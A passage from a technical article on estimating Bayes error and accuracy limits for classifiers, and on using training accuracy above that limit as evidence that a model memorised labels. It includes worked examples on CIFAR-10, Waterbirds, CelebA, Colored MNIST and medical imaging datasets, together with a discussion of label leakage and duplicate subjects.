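No model can be expected to beat the Bayes error on new examples, so Ishida and colleagues first suspected test-set overfitting, in which a model benefits from information about the test labels. This can happen directly, when the training set contains copies of test images. Ishida and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that 3% of CIFAR-10's test images have duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set. Test-set overfitting can also happen indirectly, when researchers spend years choosing between models by their scores on the same test set.

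They checked both explanations. On ciFAIR-10, which replaces the duplicated test images, the Vision Transformer's error was slightly higher. On CIFAR-10.1, a new test set built to resemble the original, it was much higher, so some overfitting may have occurred. But even on CIFAR-10.1 the error was below the estimated Bayes error, so overfitting to the original test set could not explain the whole discrepancy.

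Ishida and colleagues favour the explanation that the two sets of labels were collected differently. The creators of CIFAR-10 searched the internet for a class name such as "frog", shrank the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels, and asked people to remove the wrong ones. The label came from the search, and people only had to confirm it. The CIFAR-10H voters saw the shrunken image and had to choose one of the ten classes themselves. They were less certain, and their disagreement raised the estimated Bayes error above that of the original labels.

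To test this explanation, Ishida and colleagues drew new test labels at random from the CIFAR-10H votes and scored the Vision Transformer against them. If 80% of voters chose one class for an image, a model that predicts that class is wrong 20% of the time under the new labels, even if it matches the original label. The Vision Transformer's error on the new labels was about equal to the estimated Bayes error or slightly above it. The model had therefore beaten the estimate only on the original labels, which are more predictable.

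Test accuracy above the Bayes limit is a sign of test-set overfitting only if the limit applies to the labels used in the test. The same condition applies to training accuracy. If voters were less certain than the process that labelled the training set, their votes give an accuracy limit that is too low, and a model can exceed it without memorising anything. Collecting more votes per image does not help, because it only measures the voters' uncertainty more precisely.

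Ishida and colleagues met this condition for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, by scoring the model against labels drawn from the votes. They estimated a Bayes error of 3.48% for a two-class version, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.08 points. A ResNet-18 had an error of 3.85% on the same kind of labels, so its accuracy was below the limit, as it should be.

### Calibrating the soft labels

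If the votes and the training labels come from different processes, we can try to convert the votes into probabilities for the training labels. Soft labels are calibrated if, for instance, 70% of the examples with a soft label of 0.7 are positive. Calibration isn't enough to estimate the Bayes error correctly, as a counterexample from Ushio and colleagues shows. In it, the inputs perfectly separate two equally common classes, and every example has a soft label of 0.5. These soft labels are calibrated, since half of all examples are positive, but they give an estimated Bayes error of 50% when the true value is zero.

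Calibrated soft labels give the lowest error possible for a rule that sees only the soft label. A rule that sees the whole input can do better if the soft label leaves out useful information from the input. Calibration therefore tends to make the estimated accuracy limit too low, whereas having too few votes tends to make it too high.

Ishida and colleagues estimated the Bayes error for predicting whether a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, would be accepted. They averaged the reviewers' scores for each paper and converted the averages into probabilities of acceptance. The estimated error was between 6.8% and 9.6%, depending on the year. They assume that the decision is a random draw with the probability given by the score. If the text of the reviews also affects the decision, a rule that reads the text could have a lower error than the estimate.

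Ushio and colleagues recommend a method called isotonic calibration, which relies on the order of the soft labels and not on their exact values. It needs one label per example from the process of interest, such as the original CIFAR-10 label, and has three steps:

1. Sort the examples by soft label, from lowest to highest.
2. Replace the soft labels with the sequence of probabilities that never decreases and has the smallest squared error against the actual labels, coded as 0 and 1.
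3. Average the smaller class probability, as before.

Suppose five examples, sorted by soft label, have the actual labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The non-decreasing sequence that best fits them is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, so the estimated Bayes error is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/5, or 20%. The best single cut-off, which assigns 0 to the first example and 1 to the rest, also has an error of 20%, because it gets one of the five wrong. The two figures always agree, so the method amounts to finding the cut-off on the soft label that makes the fewest mistakes.

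If the soft labels rank the examples in the same order as their true probabilities, the estimate converges to the Bayes error. Ushio and colleagues prove that the gap between the two shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3), up to an unspecified constant. The estimate still converges if voters are too cautious about every image, provided they are more cautious about the harder ones.

On both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, estimates of the Bayes error from the uncalibrated votes were severely inflated, and isotonic calibration brought them down to a plausible level. The choice of calibration method matters, because sorting the Fashion-MNIST votes into 25 bins and using the share of positive labels in each bin gave an estimate well above the test error of a trained ResNet-18, which cannot be right. Ushio and colleagues also compared methods by replacing a known share of labels with random ones and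 checking how well the estimates tracked the change. Isotonic calibration was among the best on most datasets.

### Bounds from nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new example the label of the most similar training example. Its error rate can bound the Bayes error without human votes. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour is practically identical to the new example, so their labels are two independent draws from the same posterior. If the less likely label has probability r, the two draws differ with probability 2r(1 − r). The best possible rule errs with probability r, so the nearest-neighbour rule errs at least as often and at most twice as often.

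Averaging over all inputs gives an inequality for two classes that Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published in 1967. If R* is the Bayes error and R is the error of the nearest-neighbour rule with unlimited data, then

R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*).

Solving the right-hand side for R* gives the lower bound on the Bayes error that the memorisation test needs:

R* ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2R)) / 2.

If the nearest-neighbour rule has an error of 18%, the Bayes error is between 10% and 18%, so the accuracy limit is between 82% and 90%. The test should use the upper value, 90%. A model with a training accuracy of 88% might have memorised some labels, but this bound could not reveal it.

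Colored MNIST shows how loose the bounds can be, because its true accuracy limit using all features is known to be 85%. If the inputs are just the two bits for shape and colour and the data are unlimited, the nearest-neighbour rule has an error of 21.8%, which puts the limit between 78.2% and 87.6%. The upper bound is valid but 2.6 points above the true limit.

The nearest-neighbour rule has one advantage over human votes because it uses the dataset's own labels and every input feature, including spurious ones. Its error is therefore direct evidence about the all-features limit.

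But the guarantee holds only with unlimited data. In a finite set of photographs, the most similar picture may show a different object in a similar pose, whose label is a poor predictor. This usually raises the nearest-neighbour error, and therefore the supposed lower bound on the Bayes error, which makes the accuracy ceiling too low. Suppose the images determine their labels perfectly, but the nearest neighbour is wrong 18% of the time because the dataset is small. The formula gives a ceiling of 90%, so a model with 97% accuracy appears to have memorised training labels even if it has not.

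Example-specific features can make this worse. Suppose each input has one core number, one spurious number and 10,000 random numbers, each with as much noise as the core number. The random numbers then make up nearly all of the distance between two examples, so the nearest neighbour is almost a random choice. If its label were wrong 48% of the time, the formula would give an accuracy ceiling of 60%, even if the true limit were 93%.

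Comparing images by a pretrained network's internal features instead of their pixels can bring more relevant neighbours closer. But these features may leave out some of the image's information, which can also make the ceiling too low. They should not come from the model under test, because its features may already fit individual training labels.

### Spurious-only limits from group counts

When a dataset records the spurious feature of each example, we can estimate the spurious-only limit by counting. For each value of the spurious feature, we count the examples with the most common label, then add these counts and divide by the size of the dataset. Counting is reliable here because there are only a few groups, most of them large, unlike in a table with a row for every possible image.

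Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the training counts:

| | Land background | Water background |
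|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Predicting the type of bird from the background alone gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 examples right, so the spurious-only limit is 95.0%. This agrees with *Just Train Twice* (2021), which says that 95% of each type of bird appears on its matching background. *ExMap* (2024) gives the same four counts. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (2021) appears to swap both the bird labels and the backgrounds, which leaves the limit unchanged but makes landbirds on water the smallest group instead of waterbirds on land.

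CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, gives a different result for hair colour. Its training set has 22,880 blond and 71,629 non-blond women, and 1,387 blond and 66,874 non-blond men. Gender and hair colour are correlated, since about 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. But "not blond" is the more common label for both, so the best rule based on gender alone always predicts it. The spurious-only limit is therefore 85.1%, the accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

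LaBonte and colleagues also report counts for two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither, and the spurious feature is a negation word in the second sentence. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic comments, and the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Accuracy of always guessing the most common label | Spurious-only limit |
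|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 76.8% | 95.0% |
| CelebA | Gender | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| MultiNLI | Negation word | 33.4% | 38.1% |
| CivilComments | Mention of a group | 88.7% | 88.7% |

A spurious feature that adds no accuracy on its own can still raise the all-features limit. *Attention IoU* (2025) notes that a model trained to detect blond hair may use gendered parts of the face as well as the hair. When the hair is hidden, the odds against "blond" are about 3 to 1 for a woman and 48 to 1 for a man, so the best answer is "not blond" for both. Suppose a dim photograph shows hair that is 10 times as likely to look that way if the label is "blond" than if it is "not blond". If the hair evidence is independent of gender given the label, the best answer becomes "blond" for a woman but stays "not blond" for a man. Gender also lowers the log-loss floor from 0.421 to 0.363 nats, even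 when the hair is hidden.

The spurious-only limit is a lower bound on the all-features limit. A Waterbirds model with 95% training accuracy may have learned only the background, and one with 97% has not necessarily memorised anything, since it may also have learned what the birds look like. Held-out accuracy gives a tighter lower bound. The best average test accuracies in the main comparison by Sagawa and colleagues in 2019 were 97.4% on Waterbirds and 95.8% on CelebA, so the networks that reached 100% in training exceeded the all-features limit by at most about 2.6 points on Waterbirds and 4.2 points on CelebA.

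These figures apply to the training mix of backgrounds. In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, half of each type of bird is on land and half on water, so the background carries no information about the type. The best rule based on the background alone is then to answer "landbird" every time, which is right for 77.8% of the images. When Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, they weight the test groups by their shares of the training set. Test accuracy needs the same weighting before it can be compared with the limit for the training distribution.

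### Why human votes can miss a shortcut

When a dataset contains spurious features, human votes can underestimate the best achievable accuracy, because they leave out shortcuts that people do not use. A person deciding whether a picture shows a waterbird looks at the bird. If the bird is too blurred to identify, a careful voter is unsure, even though the background would give the right label 95% of the time. The votes therefore estimate something close to the core-only limit, which a model can exceed by using the background, without memorising anything.

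Colored MNIST makes the gap easy to calculate. Suppose people look at the coloured digits and vote on whether each is 0–4 or 5–9. They agree almost every time, so the uncalibrated votes give an accuracy limit near 100%, which is too high because the voters don't know that the dataset's creators flipped 25% of the labels. Calibrating the votes against the final labels lowers the estimate to 75%, the core-only limit. A network that only follows colour would exceed this limit and appear to have memorised.

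Isotonic calibration cannot close this gap by itself, because it assumes that the votes already rank images correctly by their probability of having label 1. A red 4 is more likely to have label 1 than a green 7 is, but voters who judge only the shape rank the green 7 higher.

If the dataset records the spurious feature, calibrating the votes separately for each of its values fixes the problem. Among the green digits, those from 0 to 4 have label 1 5.6% of the time and those from 5 to 9 34.6% of the time, so the votes rank the green digits correctly, and they do the same for the red digits. Averaging the smaller class probability over both colours gives a Bayes error of 15%, which corresponds to the correct all-features accuracy limit of 85%. The method works if the votes rank the examples correctly *within* each group and each group has enough examples for reliable calibration.

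Systematic labelling mistakes can also make the accuracy estimated from human votes fall below the all-features limit. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species labelled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset are really landbirds. An expert would vote "landbird" and disagree with the dataset each time, but a model can learn to label these species as waterbirds in new photographs. The mistakes are predictable from the image, so they do not lower the all-features limit, although a comparison with expert votes would count them as unavoidable errors.

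Separate calibration accounts only for spurious features that someone has identified and recorded. If the images contain a shortcut nobody has noticed, the estimated limit may still be too low.

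## Comparing training accuracy with the limit

Once we know the all-features limit, we can test for memorisation by subtracting it from training accuracy to get the excess accuracy. No rule chosen independently of the training labels can be expected to beat the limit, but a trained network can, because it was fitted to the same labels it is scored on. Feldman's memorisation score measures how much including an example in the training set raises the probability that the network predicts that example's label correctly. In expectation, the average score over a training set is at least as large as the excess accuracy.

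### The proof

We assume the training set has n examples drawn independently from the training distribution. A is the training accuracy, and A* is the all-features limit.

1. Remove example i and train on the other n − 1. The resulting model has never used the label yᵢ, so example i is to this model a fresh draw from the distribution. The model's average chance of predicting yᵢ correctly is therefore at most A*, whatever it has learned from the other examples.
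2. Put example i back and train on all n. Averaged over every i, the chance that this model predicts yᵢ correctly is the expected training accuracy, E[A].
3. The memorisation score of example i is its chance in step 2 minus its chance in step 1. Averaging over all examples and all possible training sets gives

E[average memorisation score] = E[A] − E[accuracy on left-out examples] ≥ E[A] − A*.

The right-hand side is the expected excess accuracy. The argument holds for any type of model, loss, length of training, and mixture of core and spurious features, as long as the examples are independent. If the training set contains a copy of example i, removing example i still leaves its label in the training set, so the first step fails.

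The same reasoning applies to log loss. If a model is trained without an example, its expected loss on that example is at least the log-loss floor. Including the example in training must therefore lower the loss on it, on average, by at least the floor minus the expected training loss. On pooled Colored MNIST, the floor is 0.354 nats, so an expected training loss of 0.300 nats would imply an average reduction of at least 0.054 nats.

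### Why the test works in one direction only

The proof loses information at a single point, where it replaces the accuracy on left-out examples with the limit. Keeping both terms gives

average memorisation score = excess accuracy + (limit − accuracy on left-out examples),

again in expectation. The term in brackets is never negative, so a positive excess is a lower bound on the average score. A zero or negative excess leaves the average score undetermined, because the bracket can be large.

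For example, suppose a model stores half of the Colored MNIST training labels and guesses the rest at random. It scores 75% in training and the limit is 85%, so the excess is −10 points. Its accuracy on left-out examples is 50%, so the bracket is 35 points and its average memorisation score is 0.25.

Anyone who has held-out examples from the training distribution can estimate the average score without the limit, from the gap between training and held-out accuracy. But papers on spurious correlations often report test accuracy only for data in which the correlation has changed. The ordinary network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. Memorisation does not explain most of that 70-point gap, since a rule that follows only colour would fall from 85% to 10%. Comparing training accuracy with the limit still allows a test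 for memorisation when no other test accuracy is available.

### What an excess leaves open

An average score of 0.024 could mean that 2.4% of the examples have a score of 1 and the rest have a score of 0, or that every example has a score of 0.024. Since no score exceeds 1, the share of examples with a positive score is at least as large as the average, but the excess does not show which examples they are.

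Finding the memorised examples takes many more training runs. Removing examples one at a time needs on the order of 1/σ² runs per example to estimate memorisation with a standard deviation of σ, or about 100 runs per example for σ = 0.1, so Feldman and Zhang used random subsets instead.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) applies the subset method on a small scale, to models that predict the sum of several digits. The digit 9 was rare in training. Because the output was a number, each example's score was the reduction in loss from including it, not the gain in accuracy. The scores came from 100 models, each trained on a random 32,000 of the 40,000 examples. Scores for examples containing a 9 varied widely, with an average of 2.41, a standard deviation of 7.54 and a maximum of 80.38.

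Even a complete list of scores is not enough to tell useful memorisation from useless memorisation. *SoK* points out that the score does not measure whether an example helps the model with other examples.

An excess over the limit also does not reveal the mechanism that produced it. A model might store a near-copy of a photograph or bend its decision boundary slightly around a cluster of photographs, and either could produce the same excess.

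### Making the comparison

The proof concerns averages over many possible training sets, while in practice there is usually one. The training labels may happen to follow the best rule more closely than usual, which would raise the accuracy of a model that had memorised nothing. Four steps allow for this:

1. Score the optimal rule on the same training examples as the model.
2. Subtract the rule's score from the model's training accuracy.
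3. Compare the difference with the sampling error.
4. If the difference is clearly positive, report the share of unavoidable errors that the model fitted.

The first step, comparing the model with the background rule on the same photographs, removes much of the effect of chance. Suppose the limit A* is 90% for a set of 1,000 cow and camel photographs, but the background happens to match the animal in 912 of them. A model that gets 915 right has a training accuracy A of 91.5%, which is 1.5 points above the limit but only 0.3 points above the rule that follows the background. The rule's expected accuracy is exactly A*, so the difference between the model's accuracy and the rule's has the same expected value as A − A*, usually with less noise.

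If only the limit is available, as with most published results, the sampling error has to account for all the random variation in the labels. For a rule with expected accuracy a, the standard error of its accuracy on n independent examples is √(a(1 − a)/n). Setting a = A* gives how far the best rule's score would typically be from the limit.

If the optimal rule's answers are available, we can also compare the model with the rule on the photographs where they disagree. In a two-class problem, exactly one of them is right on each of these. A model fixed before seeing the labels would be right on at most half of them on average, because the rule always gives the more probable label. If there are 25 disagreements, the standard deviation is 2.5, so chance could easily explain the model being right on 14 but is a poor explanation for 23.

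The last step puts the excess on a common scale:

share of unavoidable errors fitted = (A − A*) / (1 − A*).

Dividing training accuracy's excess over the limit by the Bayes error gives the share of unavoidable errors it represents. An excess of two percentage points is a fifth of these errors if the limit is 90%, but two-thirds if the limit is 97%. The share is a net figure, so a model that fits 80 exceptions but gets 30 ordinary examples wrong counts as fitting only 50 exceptions.

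### Fitting is a matter of degree

Training accuracy can clearly exceed the limit even if the model does not store examples, because any procedure that sets its parameters from the labels fits some of their noise. A lookup table shows the size of this effect.

Suppose the labels are coin flips, so the limit is 50%. Sort the training examples into cells using some property of the inputs, with m examples in each cell, and predict the more common label in each cell. The number of positive labels in a cell varies around m/2 with a standard deviation of √m/2, and its average distance from m/2 is about √(m/2π). Dividing by m gives the expected training accuracy,

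1/2 + 1/√(2πm).

The approximation is good for all but the smallest cells. The table below gives exact values, rounded to one decimal place.

| Examples per cell | Expected training accuracy | Expected accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 or 3 | 75.0% | 50% |
| 10 | 62.3% | 50% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.3% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 50.4% | 50% |

With one example per cell, the lookup table is a list of stored labels. With 100 per cell, it stores a single bit for every 100 examples, which few people would call memorisation in the everyday sense. Yet the memorisation score is still positive on average. If each cell has 101 examples, ties cannot occur, and the vote is 51 to 50 in about 16% of cells. Removing one of the 51 leaves a tie, which a coin toss settles, so each of those 51 examples has a score of 0.5. Every other example has a score of zero. The average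 is about 0.04, which equals the excess of training accuracy over the limit because accuracy on new examples is exactly at the limit.

Training accuracy can exceed the limit by a statistically significant margin even when the model has fitted only a small share of the unavoidable errors. With 500 cells of 100 examples, the standard error is 0.22 points, so training accuracy four points above the limit is an excess of about 18 standard errors. The fitting is certainly real, but it accounts for only 8% of the unavoidable errors.

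A bound shows how large an excess can arise when training merely picks the best of a limited set of rules. Let H be a set of |H| rules fixed before anyone draws the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that one fixed rule scores at least t above its expected accuracy on n examples is at most e^(−2nt²). The chance that any rule in H does so is at most |H| times as large. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H has a training accuracy of no more than

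A* + √(ln(|H|/δ) / 2n).

With 95% confidence, choosing the best of 1,000 fixed rules on 10,000 examples therefore produces an excess of at most 2.2 points, so a smaller excess would be unremarkable. The lookup table with 500 cells can represent 2⁵⁰⁰ rules, because each cell has two possible answers. On 50,000 examples, its bound is 5.9 points, somewhat more than its average gain of four points.

For a whole neural network, the bound is usually too loose to help. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) describes the network that Arjovsky and colleagues used on Colored MNIST as having two hidden layers of 390 units. The connections between those layers alone have 152,100 weights. If each weight is a 32-bit number, the bound on the excess is over 500 percentage points for 50,000 images, so any training accuracy is consistent with it. The bound can still rule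 out simpler explanations, because an excess above the bound for a small set of rules cannot plausibly come from choosing among those rules.

### Colored MNIST: a small but clear excess

Arjovsky and colleagues did not test their networks for memorisation. The interpretations that follow are based on new calculations from published accuracies and do not appear in the papers.

Their ordinary network exceeded the all-features limit by 2.4 points on average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs.

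The sampling error depends on the number of training images, which differs between sources. The original settings imply 50,000, since each batch has 25,000 images and is half of the dataset. Ahuja and colleagues, who rebuilt the dataset, give 30,000 images for each of the two training environments, or 60,000 in all. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (Alesiani, Yu and Niepert, 2023) also gives 30,000 per environment, for a version where the task is to separate even digits from odd ones.

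The choice makes little difference:

| | 50,000 images | 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Errors expected from the best rule | 7,500 | 9,000 |
| Errors at 87.4% accuracy | 6,300 | 7,560 |
| Standard error of the best rule's accuracy | 0.16 points | 0.15 points |
| Excess in standard errors | 15.0 | 16.5 |

These figures treat the average as coming from one training set. If each run drew new label flips, the average over ten runs would be more precise. Either way, luck in the labels is not a credible explanation. The network fitted 2.4/15, or about 16%, of the unavoidable errors, and its average memorisation score was at least about 0.024.

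Learning how much to trust shape and colour cannot account for the excess. There are only 16 possible rules that use just these two bits, and for them the bound at 95% confidence is 0.76 points with 50,000 images. A fixed set would need more than 10²³ rules before the bound reached 2.4 points. The lookup table would gain about 2.3 points over the limit if it sorted the images by shape and colour, then split them by irrelevant details into cells of four or five images. The network's excess is therefore about what a table with more than 10,000 cells would achieve, although the network need not work in a similar way.

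A network trained on this dataset does not necessarily memorise it. In the experiments by Ahuja and colleagues, ordinary training reached a training accuracy of 84.88%, slightly below the limit and within one standard error of it. They also applied the same scheme of flipped labels and spurious cues to three other image collections, so the limit is 85% there too. Training accuracies on these were 83.17%, 83.49% and 85.01%, so none meaningfully exceeded the limit. The networks they describe for their own method use dropout, which switches off random units during training and makes individual labels harder to fit. If their ordinary training also used dropout, that may explain why their networks did not exceed the limit when Arjovsky and colleagues' network did.

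Ahuja and colleagues also list training accuracies of 84.84% and 84.95% for networks trained on only the first and only the second environment, respectively. Comparing these figures with the wrong limit could easily mislead. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the first environment's images, so the first figure would be well above the limit if it referred to that environment alone. The second would be well below its environment's limit of 90%. A rule that follows colour would score almost exactly these accuracies on the two environments together, so both figures probably refer to the pooled images, and neither is evidence of memorisation.

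Arjovsky and colleagues also trained a network on grayscale copies of the images. Without colour, the limit is 75%, and this network scored 73.5% in training. Its accuracy did not exceed the limit, but this does not rule out memorisation.

Removing the colour also removes the difference between the training and test environments, so the gap between training and test accuracy here estimates the average memorisation score. The network scored 73.0% on test images, 0.5 points below its training accuracy. The grayscale network of Ahuja and colleagues had a similar gap, with 71.81% in training and 71.36% in testing. These gaps are only weak evidence of slight memorisation, because the spread between runs is about as large. But a memorisation score of about 0.005 is compatible with a training accuracy 1.5 points below the limit.

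### Sagawa and colleagues' synthetic data: every unavoidable error fitted

The synthetic training set of Sagawa and colleagues has 3,000 examples and an all-features limit of 93.0%, so the best rule is expected to make about 210 errors, with a standard deviation of about 11 given the fixed group sizes. Their largest models made no training errors, so training accuracy exceeded the limit by 7.0 points. These models fitted all of the unavoidable errors, and their average memorisation score was at least 0.07.

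No fixed rule could plausibly have classified all 3,000 examples correctly. A rule with an error rate of at least 7% would do so with a probability of at most 0.93³⁰⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10⁹⁴. Even the best of a trillion such rules would have no realistic chance.

The excess would be the same 7.0 points whatever general rule the models had learned alongside the memorised examples. Any model with zero training error has to fit all the exceptions to its own rule, and the number of exceptions depends on the rule:

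| General rule the model has learned | Expected exceptions to fit | Average memorisation score |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule from both features | 210 | 0.07 |
| Follow the spurious features | 300 | 0.10 |
| Follow the core features | 476 | 0.16 |

Sagawa and colleagues argue that large models rely on spurious features because such models tend towards solutions that require less memorisation. The last two rows quantify this explanation. Following the spurious features leaves 300 exceptions to memorise, 176 fewer than following the core features. Using both well leaves fewer still.

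The models' test results help to distinguish these cases. A model that used only the spurious features would misclassify nearly all new minority examples, while one that used only the core features would misclassify about 16%. The largest models had a worst-group test error of about 55%, which is between the two. Since they classified every minority training example correctly, their average memorisation score in that group was about 0.55. If they had only stored the exceptions to the spurious features, the score would have been close to 1, so they must also have learned something general from the core features.

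## False alarms: accuracy above the computed limit without memorisation

Training accuracy above the all-features limit implies memorisation only if the limit is right and the training examples are independent. The limit may be wrong because it omits a feature that the model uses, or because it relies on a correlation measured on other data. Copies of one photograph, or several scans of one patient, are not independent examples. Any of these problems can put training accuracy above the computed limit even if the model does not depend on any individual label.

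### An overlooked feature

Suppose each picture in a two-class training set has three cues to its label. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, colour 85% and border style 75%. The classes are balanced and the cues are independent given the label. Someone who overlooks the borders computes an accuracy limit of 85%, because colour outweighs shape whenever the two disagree.

With the border, any two of the three cues outweigh the third when they agree, so the best rule becomes a majority vote.

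| Cues that point to the correct label | Share of pictures | Following colour | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 47.8% | right | right |
| Colour and one other | 31.9% | right | right |
| Colour only | 5.3% | right | wrong |
| Shape and border, but not colour | 8.4% | wrong | right |
| Shape only, border only or none | 6.6% | wrong | wrong |

The majority vote is right and following colour is wrong on 8.4% of the pictures, and the reverse is true on 5.3%, so the true limit is 88.1%. A training accuracy of 87.4% would be 2.4 points above the computed limit but 0.7 points below the true one, so it would be no evidence either way about memorisation. A larger training set does not help, because the error comes from the computed limit rather than from sampling.

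The ordinary network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on Colored MNIST also scored 87.4%, but a third cue cannot explain its score. Colour is the only part of the image that the final label affects. Stroke slant and thickness can only help a network recognise the digit, and the calculation already assumes perfect recognition. To add a third cue, their code would have to copy the final label into the image a second time, for example as a border.

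Real datasets rarely come with such a guarantee, because nobody has the code that generated them. A photograph carries traces of the camera, the lighting and the software that saved it, and any of these may correlate with the label. Training a second model on pictures with the object masked out can help find such cues. If it predicts the labels of new pictures better than the known spurious features allow, the calculation has left something out. If it does no better, there may still be a cue it did not learn.

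### Label leakage from collection and preprocessing

Pooling data from several places can make the place a cue to the label. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined chest X-rays from two American hospitals. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. A network could identify the hospital a new X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy.

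They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random image with pneumonia ranks above a random image without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and ranking the images by hospital alone gave 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new patients from the two combined. Its AUC was lower within each hospital, at 0.805 in one and 0.733 in the other, and was 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system in Indiana. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. Memorising training labels could not have produced this score, because the test patients were not in the training set.

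Zech and colleagues also varied how common pneumonia was at each hospital while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When it was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the AUC was higher than with equal rates on new images from those two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

Accuracy alone could hide this leak. "No pneumonia" is the more common label at both hospitals, so the best rule that uses only the hospital is right for 89.7% of the images, the same as always answering "no pneumonia". But the odds of pneumonia are about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai, so knowing the hospital can change the best answer when an X-ray is unclear. Even without any information from the lungs, knowing the hospital lowers the minimum log-loss from 0.331 to 0.224 nats. A limit based on radiologists' readings of the lungs would leave out this information, just as limits based on human votes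 leave out other shortcuts.

File properties can also reveal the source. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, examined a popular collection of brain scans that merges three older ones. The scans without tumours come from one source and those with tumours from others. A model given only properties such as file size, image dimensions and compression settings distinguished the two classes with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 95.9%. ResNet-50, an image network given the scans themselves, reached 96.7%.

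The image networks in that comparison received resized pixels without the file properties, so 95.9% is not a lower bound on their limit. The computed limit may still be too low, because resizing and compression leave traces in the pixels that the networks could use. If a model receives the file properties as inputs, a classifier that uses only those properties gives a lower bound on the model's limit through its accuracy on new examples. This check takes minutes and doesn't require an image network.

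Preprocessing can also write a label directly into the inputs. Suppose a program replaces each patient's postcode with the share of training patients there who have a disease. If a postcode has only one training patient, the new value is that patient's own label. A model can use this value to score 100% on such patients without storing anything. The whole procedure has memorised the label in Feldman's sense, but the memorisation happened in the program rather than the model. Calculating each patient's value from only the other patients fixes this.

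### Duplicates and repeated subjects

The proof that excess accuracy implies memorisation fails when the training set contains copies of an example, because leaving out one copy still leaves its label in the others. Several records from one person cause the same problem if they all carry the same label, even a mistaken one.

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, demonstrated this with brain scans from 200 people. They gave each person a random label, "Alzheimer's" or "healthy". Each scan consists of many two-dimensional slices, and every slice received its person's label. They then trained three networks, dividing the data either by slice or by person.

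| Division of the data | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| By slice, with the same people in both parts | 99.1–100% | 93.7–95.9% |
| By person | 63.4–84.5% | 49.3–53.4% |

No rule has an expected accuracy above 50% on new people. When the data were divided by slice, training accuracy exceeded this limit by about 50 points, but it exceeded held-out accuracy by only 4 to 5 points. The average memorisation score of a single slice was therefore about 0.05. The networks matched new slices to people in the training data and gave them the labels of those people's other slices.

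Whether this is a false alarm depends on whether the unit is a slice or a person. The networks depended very little on the label of any one slice, but heavily on people's labels. The accuracy limit is 50% for a slice from a new person and much higher for a new slice from a person in the training set. To test whether a model has memorised people's labels, we have to leave all of a person's slices out of training.

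Memorisation scores based on leaving out single examples can miss this kind of dependence. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared models trained with and without particular texts, and near-duplicates were easy to find among the texts with low memorisation scores. A text may score low only because the training data also contains a near-duplicate of it.

Including multiple images of the same person also makes chance results look significant. Vangala and colleagues traced part of the brain-scan collection to an older set with 3,064 slices from only 233 patients. Suppose a general rule has an expected accuracy of 90% and gets either all or none of a patient's slices right. Treating the slices as independent gives a standard error of 0.5 points. If every patient has the same number of slices, the correct figure is 2.0 points, so chance could easily produce an excess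 of two points.

When the dataset records who each example came from, a shuffling test can detect recognition of subjects. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* describes the procedure for data in which each subject has a single label:

1. Shuffle the diagnoses among the subjects, so that all records from one subject still share a label.
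2. Train a new model on some of the records and test it on others from the same subjects.
3. Repeat this many times. If the average accuracy is above chance, the models are recognising subjects, because the shuffled labels have no other link to the records.

*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* applied this test to movement recordings and confirmed that subject identity was inflating accuracy. A classifier trained to identify the child was right every time.

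A classifier may be able to recognise subjects in data that also contain a real signal. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, a classifier trained only to recognise people from brain recordings perfectly separated depressed from healthy people once each identity was replaced by that person's diagnosis. An ordinary classifier still reached an AUC of 0.939 on recordings from new people.

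### A correlation strength from another split or environment

The 85% limit for Colored MNIST holds only if the two training environments are the same size. If three-quarters of the images came from the environment with the stronger correlation, colour would agree with the label 87.5% of the time, and a training accuracy of 87.4% would be below the limit. The published settings use equal sizes, so this does not explain why the network exceeded 85%.

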